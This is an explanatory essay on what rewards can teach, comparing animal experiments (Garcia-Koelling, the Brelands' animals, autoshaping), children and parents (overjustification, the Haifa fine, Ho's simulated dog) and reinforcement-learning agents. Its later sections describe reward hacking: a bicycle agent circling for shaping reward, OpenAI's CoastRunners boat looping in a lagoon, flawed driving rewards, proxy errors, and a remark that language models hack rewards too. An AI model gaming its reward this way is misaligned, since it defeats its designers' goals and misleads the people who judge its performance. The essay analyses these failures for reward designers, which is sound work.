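The prominent psychologist Gregory Kimble supported the third assumption in 1956, claiming that an animal could learn to make almost any response to any stimulus it could perceive. Garcia and Koelling tested this claim in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966) using laboratory rats, so critics could not attribute the result to an unusual species.

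The rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and their licks set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several sessions, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

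Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* why this design was so effective. If taste were just easier to notice, both groups would have avoided it more, and if illness were just the stronger punishment, the sick rats would have avoided both kinds of cue more. Neither explanation predicts that the two groups would differ in which cue they avoided more. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals nevertheless rejected the original paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets and found that shock made rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid a particular taste.

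Both experiments lacked the control groups needed to rule out another explanation. Illness makes rats temporarily wary of new tastes, and shock makes them wary of unfamiliar lights and noises, so the rats might have avoided these cues without learning to connect them with illness or shock.

Miller and Domjan ruled this out in 1981. They gave each rat in their trained groups a single pairing of light or taste with either shock or illness. The next day, they gave it the other of the two, so every trained rat had experienced both shock and illness before the final test. Rats almost completely stopped drinking if light had preceded shock or taste had preceded illness. They showed no sign of learning if taste had preceded shock or light had preceded illness. Other researchers have taught rats to associate taste with shock, but only under very different conditions.

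A single number would not produce this pattern. Suppose an engineer scored both shock and illness as −1 and trained a network on the rats' experience. The policy-gradient update would make drinking less likely after either event, but the score would contain no information about whether the taste or the light was responsible. The rat's nervous system is predisposed, before any training, to link each event with one cue more than the other.

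This bias also helps rats learn to avoid a taste when illness follows hours later. Domjan notes that nobody has found learning with delays of four to six hours in other situations, and Skinner's dog trainer had less than a second to reinforce a behaviour. The rat's evolved bias solves part of the credit-assignment problem, at least for food.

### How behaviourists explained the failures

Skinner had already offered an explanation for behaviour that does not produce a reward. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he argued that a reward strengthens whatever behaviour it happens to follow, even if that behaviour did not cause it. Breland and Breland accepted that this might explain one of their exhibits, the dancing chicken. The chicken only had to stand on a platform for 15 seconds, but it scratched at the surface the whole time, so visitors thought it was dancing to a jukebox. A chance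 reward could have strengthened the first scratches. But this explanation works less well for the group, because more than half of the chickens developed the same scratching, and even less well for the birds that chased the baseball, because food had never followed chasing.

A better explanation came from *classical conditioning*, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. In this kind of learning, an animal comes to respond to a signal because food regularly follows it. In *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, Brown and Jenkins (1968) repeatedly lit a small disc, called a key, then gave pigeons grain regardless of what they did. The review *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of 70 birds pecked the lit key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Birds in comparison groups that didn't see the light before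 the food did not reliably peck. Psychologists had treated the peck as a standard example of behaviour learned through its consequences, but these pigeons pecked without a trainer shaping or requiring it, an effect Brown and Jenkins called *autoshaping*.

The form of the response depends on what the signal predicts. Behaviorist Book Club's *The form of the auto-shaped response with food or water reinforcers* summarises a 1973 experiment on pigeons by Jenkins and colleagues. The birds pecked sharply at a key, as if eating, when it signalled food, and their movements resembled drinking when it signalled water.

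If a coin regularly comes before food, a raccoon may begin to treat the coin as food. This would explain why hunger made the pigs worse and why the rubbing increased with training, since every reward paired the coin with food again. The explanation fits the Brelands' cases well, but they did not run the experiments needed to establish it, such as giving a raccoon coins and food together without requiring it to do anything.

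Autoshaping explains the failures by principles that behaviourists already accepted, but it doesn't restore the assumptions that the Brelands had attacked. Pairing a coin with food makes raccoons rub the coin and pigs root at it, and a trainer can predict which behaviour to expect only by knowing the species. Food also strengthens the action that earned it while changing how the animal treats the objects that signal it. In the Brelands' displays, these two effects worked against each other.

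Some behaviour analysts thought the Brelands were deserting them. Marian Breland (later Bailey) recalled in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms* that Skinner thought so too at first, but that they made up. Skinner discussed inherited behaviour and compared reinforcement with natural selection in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969).

The Brelands also kept using reward. CattleDog Publishing credits their company with training more than 15,000 animals of 140 species over 47 years. Other trainers have had similar success. *The Power of Reinforcement*, an essay on applying these methods to people, quotes the writer Amy Sutherland, who watched students at a school for exotic-animal trainers reward small steps to teach hyenas to pirouette, baboons to skateboard and cougars to offer their paws for a nail clipping.

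### What the trainer and the animal contributed

Many of the successes started from something the animal was already inclined to do. Pigeons peck at food, and Skinner's team changed their missile equipment to use this. The Brelands created the dancing chicken show after failing to make chickens stand still. The University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences* points out that the ducks that played guitar for the Brelands' audiences were dabbling at the strings as they would for food. The Brelands put the cage back when chickens chased the baseball.

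The rewards still taught the animals something new. The pigeon's peck was inherited, but the bird learned from the trainer's rewards to peck the word DIAMONDS after seeing a red three. A pirouetting hyena is probably further from its natural behaviour than a scratching chicken, though its training must also start with movements that a hyena can make. These cases suggest that reward can do less than Skinner first thought, but it can still combine and redirect an animal's existing behaviour in ways that don't occur in nature, provided the trainer finds a sequence of steps and the result doesn't compete with a stronger instinct.

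### A network has no instincts

The comparison with a neural network holds for the first of these conditions. A policy can only receive a reward for an action that it takes. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner earns 1 for docking and 0 for carrying on, and docks with probability p. A docking moves its parameter by α(1 − p), and nothing else moves it, so the average change per attempt is

αp(1 − p)

With a step size α of 1, this is 0.25 for a robot that docks half the time and about 0.01 for one that docks once in a hundred attempts. The first robot learns about 25 times as fast from the same reward, purely because it already docked more often.

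Those inclinations come partly from the network's *architecture*, the way its designers have connected its parts. A network that processes every region of a camera image with the same weights can apply what it learns about dirt on the left to dirt on the right. A network with no memory can't learn to return to a room it saw a minute ago if nothing in its present view shows the way, however large the reward. The inclinations also come from earlier training. A language model trained on text already produces grammatical sentences and some correct answers, which a reward can then make more frequent. Engineers also choose the training tasks and often their order, as Skinner's trainers did. The Brelands' criticism of the blank slate therefore also applies to networks, even those that start with random weights.

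Instinctive drift has no close counterpart in the basic algorithm. Suppose a pig could bank its coins in one minute but takes ten, and a reward of 1 arrives at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the return is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, for the quick trip and 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002, for the slow one. Policy-gradient training with small enough steps would on average make the quick trip more common, whereas the actual pig got slower as its training went on.

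A network can also lose a skill during training, because an update for one situation alters weights that it uses in others. It can settle into useless repetition, but often because the reward function rewards it, as in Knox's grid, where stepping back and forth earned points for ever. The raccoon handled the coin like food because the coin had come to signal food. Many reinforcement-learning agents learn to predict reward, and their training uses the predictions to judge actions, but a prediction of food doesn't make a robot treat a coin as food. A network has a similar pull towards older behaviour only if its designers add one. Developers of language models often do, by penalising a model during reward training for departing too far from the text it would have produced before.

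## Children, parents and a simulated dog: how people give and read rewards

Unlike the Brelands' raccoon, a child who gets a sticker can wonder why an adult is handing out stickers, and may act on the answer. Parents and teachers rely on this without thinking about it. Raising a child is therefore a poor model of training with a numerical reward, although it is the comparison most people think of first.

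### An award for drawing

Behaviourists had trouble explaining why people and animals play and explore without being rewarded, according to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a retrospective on the work of the American psychologist Edward Deci. Psychologists came to call such behaviour *intrinsically motivated*, meaning that a person does it out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity. *Extrinsic* motivation comes from a reward that somebody attaches to the behaviour. If the two kinds of motivation added together, paying people for something they enjoy should make them do more of it, and when the payment stopped they should go back to doing it about as much as before.

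Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this at a nursery school at Stanford University and published the result in 1973 as *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*. They put out felt-tip pens during free play and picked 51 children, aged three to five, who liked drawing with them. Each child then drew for a visiting adult in another room for about six minutes. The adult showed 18 of the children a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon, and promised it to them if they drew. Another 18 got the same certificate afterwards as a surprise, and 15 got nothing.

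One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom and nobody offered an award. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate now spent 8.6% of their free time drawing. Those who had received the certificate as a surprise spent 18.1%, and those who had received nothing spent 16.7%.

The first two groups had both drawn a picture and then received a certificate. A policy-gradient update uses only the action and the reward that follows, so it would have made drawing more likely in both. Even a policy that treated the promise as part of the situation, and drew more whenever someone made one, wouldn't explain why the children who had been promised a certificate drew only half as much as the others when there was no promise.

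Lepper and his colleagues called their explanation the *overjustification* hypothesis. A child who likes drawing and also draws for a prize has two good reasons to draw, and may later conclude that the prize was the real one. The child then sees less reason to draw without a prize. The groups were small and came from a single school, so the case for the effect depends on later experiments.

### Which rewards reduce interest

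More than a hundred experiments followed, and psychologists argued for years about how to interpret them. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce, two Canadian researchers in the behaviourist tradition, combined the results of 96 of them. They found that reward did not reduce interest overall, and that praise increased it. Interest fell only when people expected a tangible reward, such as money or a prize, and received it just for taking part.

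Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. Their main measure was how long people kept doing the activity after the reward had ended and they were free to do something else. They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages in standard deviations. Rewards for taking part had an effect of −0.40, rewards for finishing a task −0.36, and rewards for doing it well −0.28. If the times follow a bell curve, −0.40 means that about two thirds of the unrewarded people spent longer on the activity than the average rewarded person did. Praise had an effect of +0.33, though it tended to help children less than students. Unexpected rewards made no reliable difference.

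Much of the disagreement came from the choice of experiments to average. Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks, and Deci and his colleagues objected that people can't lose an interest they never had. In 2001, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko analysed 145 experiments and separated the dull tasks from the interesting ones. Rewards increased people's interest in dull tasks. On interesting tasks, expected tangible rewards reduced interest if they had little to do with how well people performed, but not if people had to meet a standard to earn them.

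The two sides still disagreed about rewards for good performance, partly because they categorised the experiments differently. They agreed about children like those at the nursery school, who enjoyed an activity and expected a prize for doing any of it.

In Deci and Ryan's theory, a reward's effect depends on how the person interprets it. People lose interest if they see the reward as an attempt to steer them (a *controlling* reward), and gain interest if they see it as a sign that they are good at something (an *informational* reward). The same prize can have either effect, depending on how the adult presents it, so a table of prizes and their values would leave out part of what determines their effect.

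Rewards can still work while they last, and the promised certificate did get children to draw. The dispute is about generalisation, in this case from a room where an adult was giving out awards to one where nobody was giving them out.

### A fine that made parents later

A punishment can also increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage, as the economists Gneezy and Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind with the child when parents arrived late. For four weeks the researchers only counted the late parents. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for arriving more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not.

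At the six centres, lateness rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice its earlier level. Gneezy and Rustichini kept the fine in place for twelve weeks, and lateness did not fall when the centres dropped it.

*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes the usual explanation, which is that the fine turned the extra care into something parents could buy. Suppose that a parent feels bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and would pay 25 shekels to avoid the feeling. If the 10-shekel fine came on top of the guilt, being late would be as bad for the parent as losing 35 shekels. If the parent instead sees the fine as payment for a service, the guilt disappears and being late costs only 10 shekels. Once the centre abolishes the fine, the parent loses nothing by being late, unless the guilt comes back.

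Gneezy and Rustichini also point out that a penalty can change what people know. The agreement between a parent and a day-care centre doesn't cover everything, and before the fine nobody had said what would happen to a parent who was late every week. Perhaps the centre would ask the family to leave. Parents could infer from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still had that information after the centre dropped the fine.

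The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The fine was also tiny compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels, and a larger fine might well have worked. A French city that fined late parents got the opposite result from Haifa. It had included parents in the planning, justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, and based the amount on the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort. These parents had much less reason to think they were buying extra time.

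One can describe the Haifa parents as maximising a scalar reward by including guilt in the sums. But the centres chose only the 10-shekel fine and had no control over the guilt, which was the larger number in this example.

### Praise as payment or as a message

The people who give rewards also have expectations about how a learner will use them. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues set out two hypotheses about this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Under the *reinforcement* hypothesis, people choose rewards for a learner that will try to collect as many as it can. A boy who gets a sweet for using the toilet learns that this is a good way to get sweets. Under the *communication* hypothesis, people expect the learner to work out what the teacher wants. The boy reasons that using the toilet must be right, because his parents gave him a sweet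 for it.

In a one-step task, such as pressing a lever, both hypotheses predict the same feedback. Their predictions can differ when a task has several steps, because rewards for separate steps may add up to a reward for the wrong behaviour.

Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three grid of tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach its house at the top right without entering the garden, which covers the four tiles at the bottom right. The correct route is up the left side and along the top.

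Suppose the owner praises the dog (+0.5) for each correct step, scolds it (−0.5) for each wrong one, and gives it a biscuit (+1) for entering the house. Walking straight home earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. But one step before the house, the dog can turn down into the garden. It is scolded for this, then praised for each of the three steps back to where it turned off: left out of the garden, up, and right. The detour earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, which raises the dog's total from 2.5 to 3.5. If the day has no end and later rewards count in full, the dog earns most by repeating the detour and never going home.

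The owner rewards the dog for correcting its mistake, which gives the dog a reason to make the mistake again. Knox's grid had a similar fault, although a designer wrote its rewards in advance.

Someone training a reward maximiser would have to ensure that the detour earned no net reward. They could bring its value down to zero by raising the penalty for entering the garden to −1.5, praising the dog less for each step once it knows the way, or rewarding it only when it enters the house. The reinforcement hypothesis predicts that people will make a change like these, at least once they see the dog going round in circles. The communication hypothesis predicts that they will go on praising each correct step.

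Continued praise is harmless if the learner treats it as evidence. Such a learner considers every policy the teacher might have in mind, and asks how well each one explains the feedback so far:

P(π\* | h) ∝ P(π\*) · ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*)

Here π\* is the policy the teacher wants, h is the history, and fᵢ is the feedback for taking action aᵢ in state sᵢ. P(π\*) is how likely the learner thought that policy was before the feedback. Of the eight tiles other than the house, three allow two moves, four allow three, and the centre allows four, so there are 2³ × 3⁴ × 4 = 2,592 possible policies. Praise for going up from the start rules out half of them. If feedback is never wrong, praise for the four correct steps leaves 72, which all take the dog home by the right route and differ only in what it would do on other tiles. The learner gains no new information from hearing the same praise again,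 so it has no reason to go round the loop.

### Training the simulated dog

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, watched 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible move on the grid. Participants responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

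Ho and colleagues had expected one loop in particular, a longer version of the detour that crosses two garden tiles and returns to the start. People's feedback for its six steps added up to +1.2 on average. People may have thought that a scolding hurts a dog more than praise pleases it, which could make the loop unattractive despite its positive total, so the researchers asked them. Thirty-five of the 39 people believed that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than no feedback. Thirty-six had created at least one loop that, by their own judgement of what dogs like, a dog would want to repeat.

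Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another sixteen praised any step onto the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by walking back and forth. Neither hypothesis had predicted this, but the sixteen may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Ho's 2015 thesis *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, only one person gave feedback suited to a reward maximiser.

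People might have treated feedback as a message because the scale included words of praise and scolding. To test this, a second group of 80 people used either a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, or a purely verbal one. The type of scale made no detectable difference, as 36 of 40 people created a loop with the physical scale and 35 of 40 did with the verbal one.

A teacher who judges isolated steps by different dogs has no chance to adjust, so in the next experiments people trained one dog over several days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. After two perfect days, it walked the six-step loop, and people's total feedback for the loop still averaged +0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the average fell to +0.19, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People were thus reducing their rewards, but slowly. Ho found that 21 of 41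 people still gave the loop a positive total.

The most informative experiments used learners that actually responded to feedback. In each of three versions, 180 people trained one of six algorithms for ten simulated days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two inferred what the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the inferring algorithms to enter the house. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside, where they kept receiving praise.

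People didn't cut the praise in response. In one version, they gave slightly more to the algorithms that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. The better a reward-maximising algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse it generally did at the task. The results were similar when the learner was a simulated four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without getting mud on a white carpet.

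Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished the dog for walking backwards or entering the garden. All six algorithms learned the route from these teachers, so the task itself was not too hard.

Experience with real dogs did little to help people give feedback suited to a reward maximiser. A third of the people in the first experiment owned a dog, and their feedback was no better suited than other people's. In the experiment with two perfect days, the loops in owners' feedback gave more reward than those in other people's, at 1.16 against 0.44. In the longer version, however, people who had trained dogs reduced their rewards more as the dog improved, as Skinner instructed. Ho suggests that the tendency to ignore reward maximisation may be innate, but a few comparisons, each among about forty people, can't establish that.

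These experiments give good evidence of how people teach but only indirect evidence of how dogs learn, because nobody in them trained a real animal. Real dogs and children learn from praise, and Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that they probably interpret it as communication. But a real dog may go indoors for other reasons, such as being tired or not looking far ahead. Suppose a dog at the door can have a biscuit worth 1 now or repeat the four-step detour forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating the detour is worth about 2.1, but with 0.5 it is worth slightly less than nothing. A short-sighted reward maximiser would therefore take the biscuit, and its owner would never discover the loop.

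### Who writes a child's reward function

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objects to the phrase "we train our kids". He agrees that children learn by reinforcement, but argues that evolution built the reward function into the child's brain. In his view, parents and friends are part of the environment in which the child learns, a very different role from that of a developer training a neural network.

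He compares this with AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. Suppose it played against people hired online instead. They would affect what the program learns, but it would learn to exploit their weaknesses, perhaps with strategies none of them would have thought of, rather than imitate them or take their advice.

If the opponents wanted the program to play in a particular way, their main option would be to lose on purpose whenever it did. This would have no effect if the program was already certain to win. They would also have to decide how badly to play when it came close to what they wanted. A conservative style only shows over many moves, so if they wanted that, it's hard to say when they should start losing. Comparing two outputs in RLHF is far easier, because the person only has to pick the one that shows more of the wanted behaviour.

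The developer of the robot vacuum cleaner can edit the rule that gives +1 for a patch of dirt. A parent is more like an owner who cannot edit the code and gets the robot into the kitchen by dropping crumbs there. The crumbs work only because the code already rewards picking them up. Similarly, a sticker is an event in a child's life, and the child's brain determines how rewarding it is.

Children's brains probably reward approval directly, so a parent who controls approval controls something close to the reward. This gives parents more power than hired Go players have, but they still don't decide how rewarding approval is compared with an afternoon in the mud, and they can't keep that value the same every day. Unlike parents, developers who find that a robot has learned the wrong thing can change its reward function and train it again from the beginning.

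The nursery-school study looks less strange from this point of view. If a child's reward function responds to being steered, or to what the child believes about its own motives, a certificate doesn't add a fixed amount to the pleasure of drawing. Its value can depend on whether it was promised or came as a surprise.

### What a child's upbringing can show about a single number

Psychologists have often assumed that people learn from praise and blame through the same mechanisms as from any other good or bad outcome. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) questions this assumption. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) adds evidence against it, reporting that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message.

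Praise can even have a negative effect. In a series of studies by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, people took praise as a good sign when the teacher didn't know how able they were. When they believed that the teacher did know, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because praise for an easy task suggests low expectations. No single value for praise fits both cases, so a reward function would have to include the learner's beliefs about the teacher to fit them.

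Both hypotheses can be partly right. Ho and colleagues note that if rewards and punishments were arbitrary signals, a shock could mean "correct" as easily as a biscuit. People find it natural to use the biscuit because dogs like biscuits.

Parents' success with praise is therefore weak evidence that a scalar reward can teach complex behaviour. Four praises taught the route home only because the learner already knew what praise meant and had a list of policies to choose from. For such a learner, praise conveys information, much like one of Turing's "unemotional" channels, and the learner works out the rest of the behaviour by reasoning.

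The failures are equally weak evidence that reward functions can't specify complex behaviour. The fine in Haifa probably backfired because parents took a small penalty as permission to come late. A policy can't interpret its reward this way if it never receives the reward as an input.

The experiments are more informative about machines that people train by giving rewards. Some engineers have avoided loops by making the learner maximise only immediate feedback, but it then can't use what it has learned to plan for later rewards. Others have built machines that treat feedback as a sign of what the person wants, and Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people found these easier to teach.

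The backflip experiment combined the two approaches. The human choices served only as evidence of what the person wanted, so the robot got no reward for collecting favourable ones. But it was trained to maximise the reward model's scores. If those scores had given too much credit for the approach to a flip and too little for completing it, the robot could have ended up like the dog outside its house.

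## A bicycle and a boat: behaviour that earned reward without doing the task

The people who trained Ho's simulated dog unintentionally rewarded it for walking in circles. Engineers have made the same mistake in code, and one such case helped prompt a theorem about which extra rewards are safe to add.

### Why designers reward progress

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a program a task in which it had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal about a kilometre away. The simplest reward for reaching the goal is 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else. Researchers call a reward that comes this rarely *sparse*.

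A learner that starts out at random would hardly ever collect this reward. If the bicycle never fell over and picked a new direction at random after every metre, its typical distance from the start after n metres would be √n metres. It would have to ride about a million metres before it was typically one kilometre away, and it would probably still be in the wrong place. An untrained bicycle falls over long before riding that far.

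Designers therefore add smaller rewards for getting closer to the goal, a software version of Skinner's shaping. This often works, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists programs that play the video game Dota 2 among the successes of the method.

Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the bicycle for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. In their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and earned reward for doing so.

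If the bicycle earns 1 point (an invented figure) for each metre it gains on the goal, it can collect 60 points by riding one lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres. On one half of the lap, its distance from the goal falls from 1,030 metres to 970, which earns the 60 points. On the other half, it returns to where it started, 1,030 metres from the goal, and loses no points.

A lap is about 188 metres long, so circling earns roughly 0.3 points per metre, compared with 1 for riding straight at the goal. But the straight ride ends after earning 1,000 points. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the circling bicycle passes that total on its seventeenth lap and can keep earning points indefinitely.

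### A bonus that cancels out

The obvious repair is to charge the bicycle 1 point for each metre it loses, so that a lap earns 60 − 60 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. For the bicycle, Φ could be the distance to the goal in metres with a minus sign. A move from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the original reward, a bonus of

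F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, which is called *telescoping*. After T steps, the total is γᵀ times the final state's potential, minus the initial state's potential, Φ(s₀).

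If the run ends at the goal, where the rule sets the potential to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains of the total bonus. The same is true of a run that never ends, because γᵀ approaches 0 when γ is below 1. This amount depends only on where the bicycle started, so the bonus changes every policy's return equally, and the policy that was best without it is still the best.

Without discounting, the bicycle earns a bonus of 1,000 points for any ride that reaches the goal, whether it goes straight there or circles seventeen times first. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a bicycle that stands still at the start earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points per step. If it never moves, its discounted total is 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points. Circling forever and riding to the goal also earn a discounted total of 1,000. Only the original reward, which is given for reaching the goal, distinguishes the three.

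Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change to the reward, except rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The theorem allows any potential, but some help much more than others. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if the potential of each state were the return the best policy would earn from there. A designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, an agent crossed a grid on which one move in five went in a random direction, and they based the potential on the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They report that potentials of this kind greatly reduced learning time.

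Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding such a bonus is equivalent to using the potential as the learner's initial estimate of future reward. The potential therefore conveys some of the designer's knowledge about how to do the task, but the original reward still has to define the task.

### A good optimum and a bad learner

The theorem does not affect whether a reward function can express a behaviour, and it does not guarantee that an agent will learn that behaviour. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. Each agent saw only nearby cells. It earned up to 1 for reaching the goal and nothing if it stepped into the lava, which ended the episode.

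Some agents received a potential based on the length of the shortest route through the gap, and they learned faster than agents without a bonus. Others received a potential based on the straight-line distance, which ignores the lava. These agents learned no faster than those without a bonus, and more than twice as many of their early episodes ended in the lava.

The potential in these experiments was negative everywhere except where an episode ended, where the rule sets it to 0. Both lava and the goal end an episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the bonuses add up to the same total either way, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that still moves almost at random can be drawn to the larger immediate bonus.

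Khabibullaev and Dandekar also deliberately repeated the mistake from the bicycle experiment, rewarding progress without penalising retreat. None of the 20 agents learned the task. When such a bonus is based on straight-line distance, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells earns about 2 in the long run, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Some agents with a correct shortest-route potential also got stuck in loops, on a grid with a wall instead of lava and with a smaller field of view. The researchers suspected that the points for standing still were the cause, but changing the potential so that agents lost points for standing still didn't solve the problem.

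### The boat in the lagoon

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats and score points by hitting targets along the route, but earn none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

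The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally. Researchers call earning reward without doing the intended task *reward hacking*, and language models do it too.

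Adding a potential would not have fixed CoastRunners. Suppose finishing the race is worth 100 points and staying in the lagoon 120, and a designer adds a potential that rises from −30 at the start of the course to 0 at the end. Both policies gain 30 points, so staying in the lagoon still scores higher, by 150 to 130. The bicycle's designers had added a bad bonus to a sound goal, so fixing the bonus was enough. In CoastRunners the flaw was in the original reward, and Ng and colleagues' rule preserves that reward's ranking of policies. A designer would have to replace the score with a reward for finishing. That reward would be sparse, but a potential for progress around the course could make it easier to learn from.

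Most human players given the same score still race, because they know what a boat race is. OpenAI's suggested remedies all supply this knowledge from a source other than the score. The agent could imitate human players, people could judge its runs, or it could infer a "common sense" reward from many other games where the aim is to finish. OpenAI warned that the last approach could also go wrong. If leaving the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, an agent might infer that the penalty is also small in a setting where leaving the road is dangerous.

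The boat example counts against the view that reward cannot produce complex behaviour. The agent learned to time a loop among moving boats so that it met three targets as they reappeared. It learned this from the score and practice, without being shown how. However, the score did not specify which complex behaviour the designers wanted.

### Rewards for driving

The driving studies that Knox and his colleagues reviewed contain both kinds of fault. In his simplest example, a car earns 1 point for each stretch of road it covers and loses 1 point if it crashes. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, which is more than the 0 it would get for staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they reviewed likewise ranked crashing halfway through a trip above never setting out.

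A penalty can also get that order right and still be too small, as with Knox's imaginary car that crashes on one trip in ten. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward function for crossing intersections with a blocked view gives 1 for a successful crossing and −10 for a collision. If we ignore a small penalty for each time step, a car that crashes on one crossing in eleven averages the same reward as one that never crosses.

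Of the 19 papers in the review, 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for keeping near the middle of its lane. Knox and his colleagues examined eight of these in full. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward that defined the task, or used a shaping method known to be safe. Only two acknowledged the shaping, and only one mentioned that it could do harm. Three measured the agent's performance by the total reward it collected, and the boat in the lagoon would have counted as a success by that measure.

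Knox advises designers to first write a reward that measures the outcome, then add any hints as a separate function. They can then plot the total reward with and without the hints during training. If the total with hints rises while the total without them falls, the hints are rewarding behaviour that makes the outcome worse.

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) gave its agents extra rewards during training when they were within 200 metres of their destination. Agents could earn these only once at each place and only while getting closer, so they could not collect rewards by wandering around the goal. A longer route could still earn slightly more than a short one, but the reported results counted only the rewards for arriving.

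### How much error a proxy can contain

A reward function that stands in for what people want is a *proxy*. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a small error in a proxy can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states, pictured here as a hall, a corridor and a room. A robot waits in the hall for 100 steps on average before it enters the corridor, where each step earns a reward of −1. If it moves on to the room, it earns 1,000 and returns to the hall. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step.

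Now suppose a designer who knows that the corridor leads to the room gives the robot a reward of 50 for each step in the corridor, a twentieth of the reward for the room. A full round now earns about 10.3 per step, while staying in the corridor earns 50. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay in the corridor, which loses 1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

The same confusion of means with ends can arise when people only compare clips, as they did for the backflip. A person may choose a clip because of what the movement will lead to, but the standard method assumes they chose it for what it shows. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by what they expect to follow, the reward model will learn the value of the future as if it were the reward. Their proof that this leads to bad behaviour covers only the three-state example.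 They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can easily stay at a step towards the goal but can't easily return to the goal itself.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises its expected return can lower the expected true return. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen.

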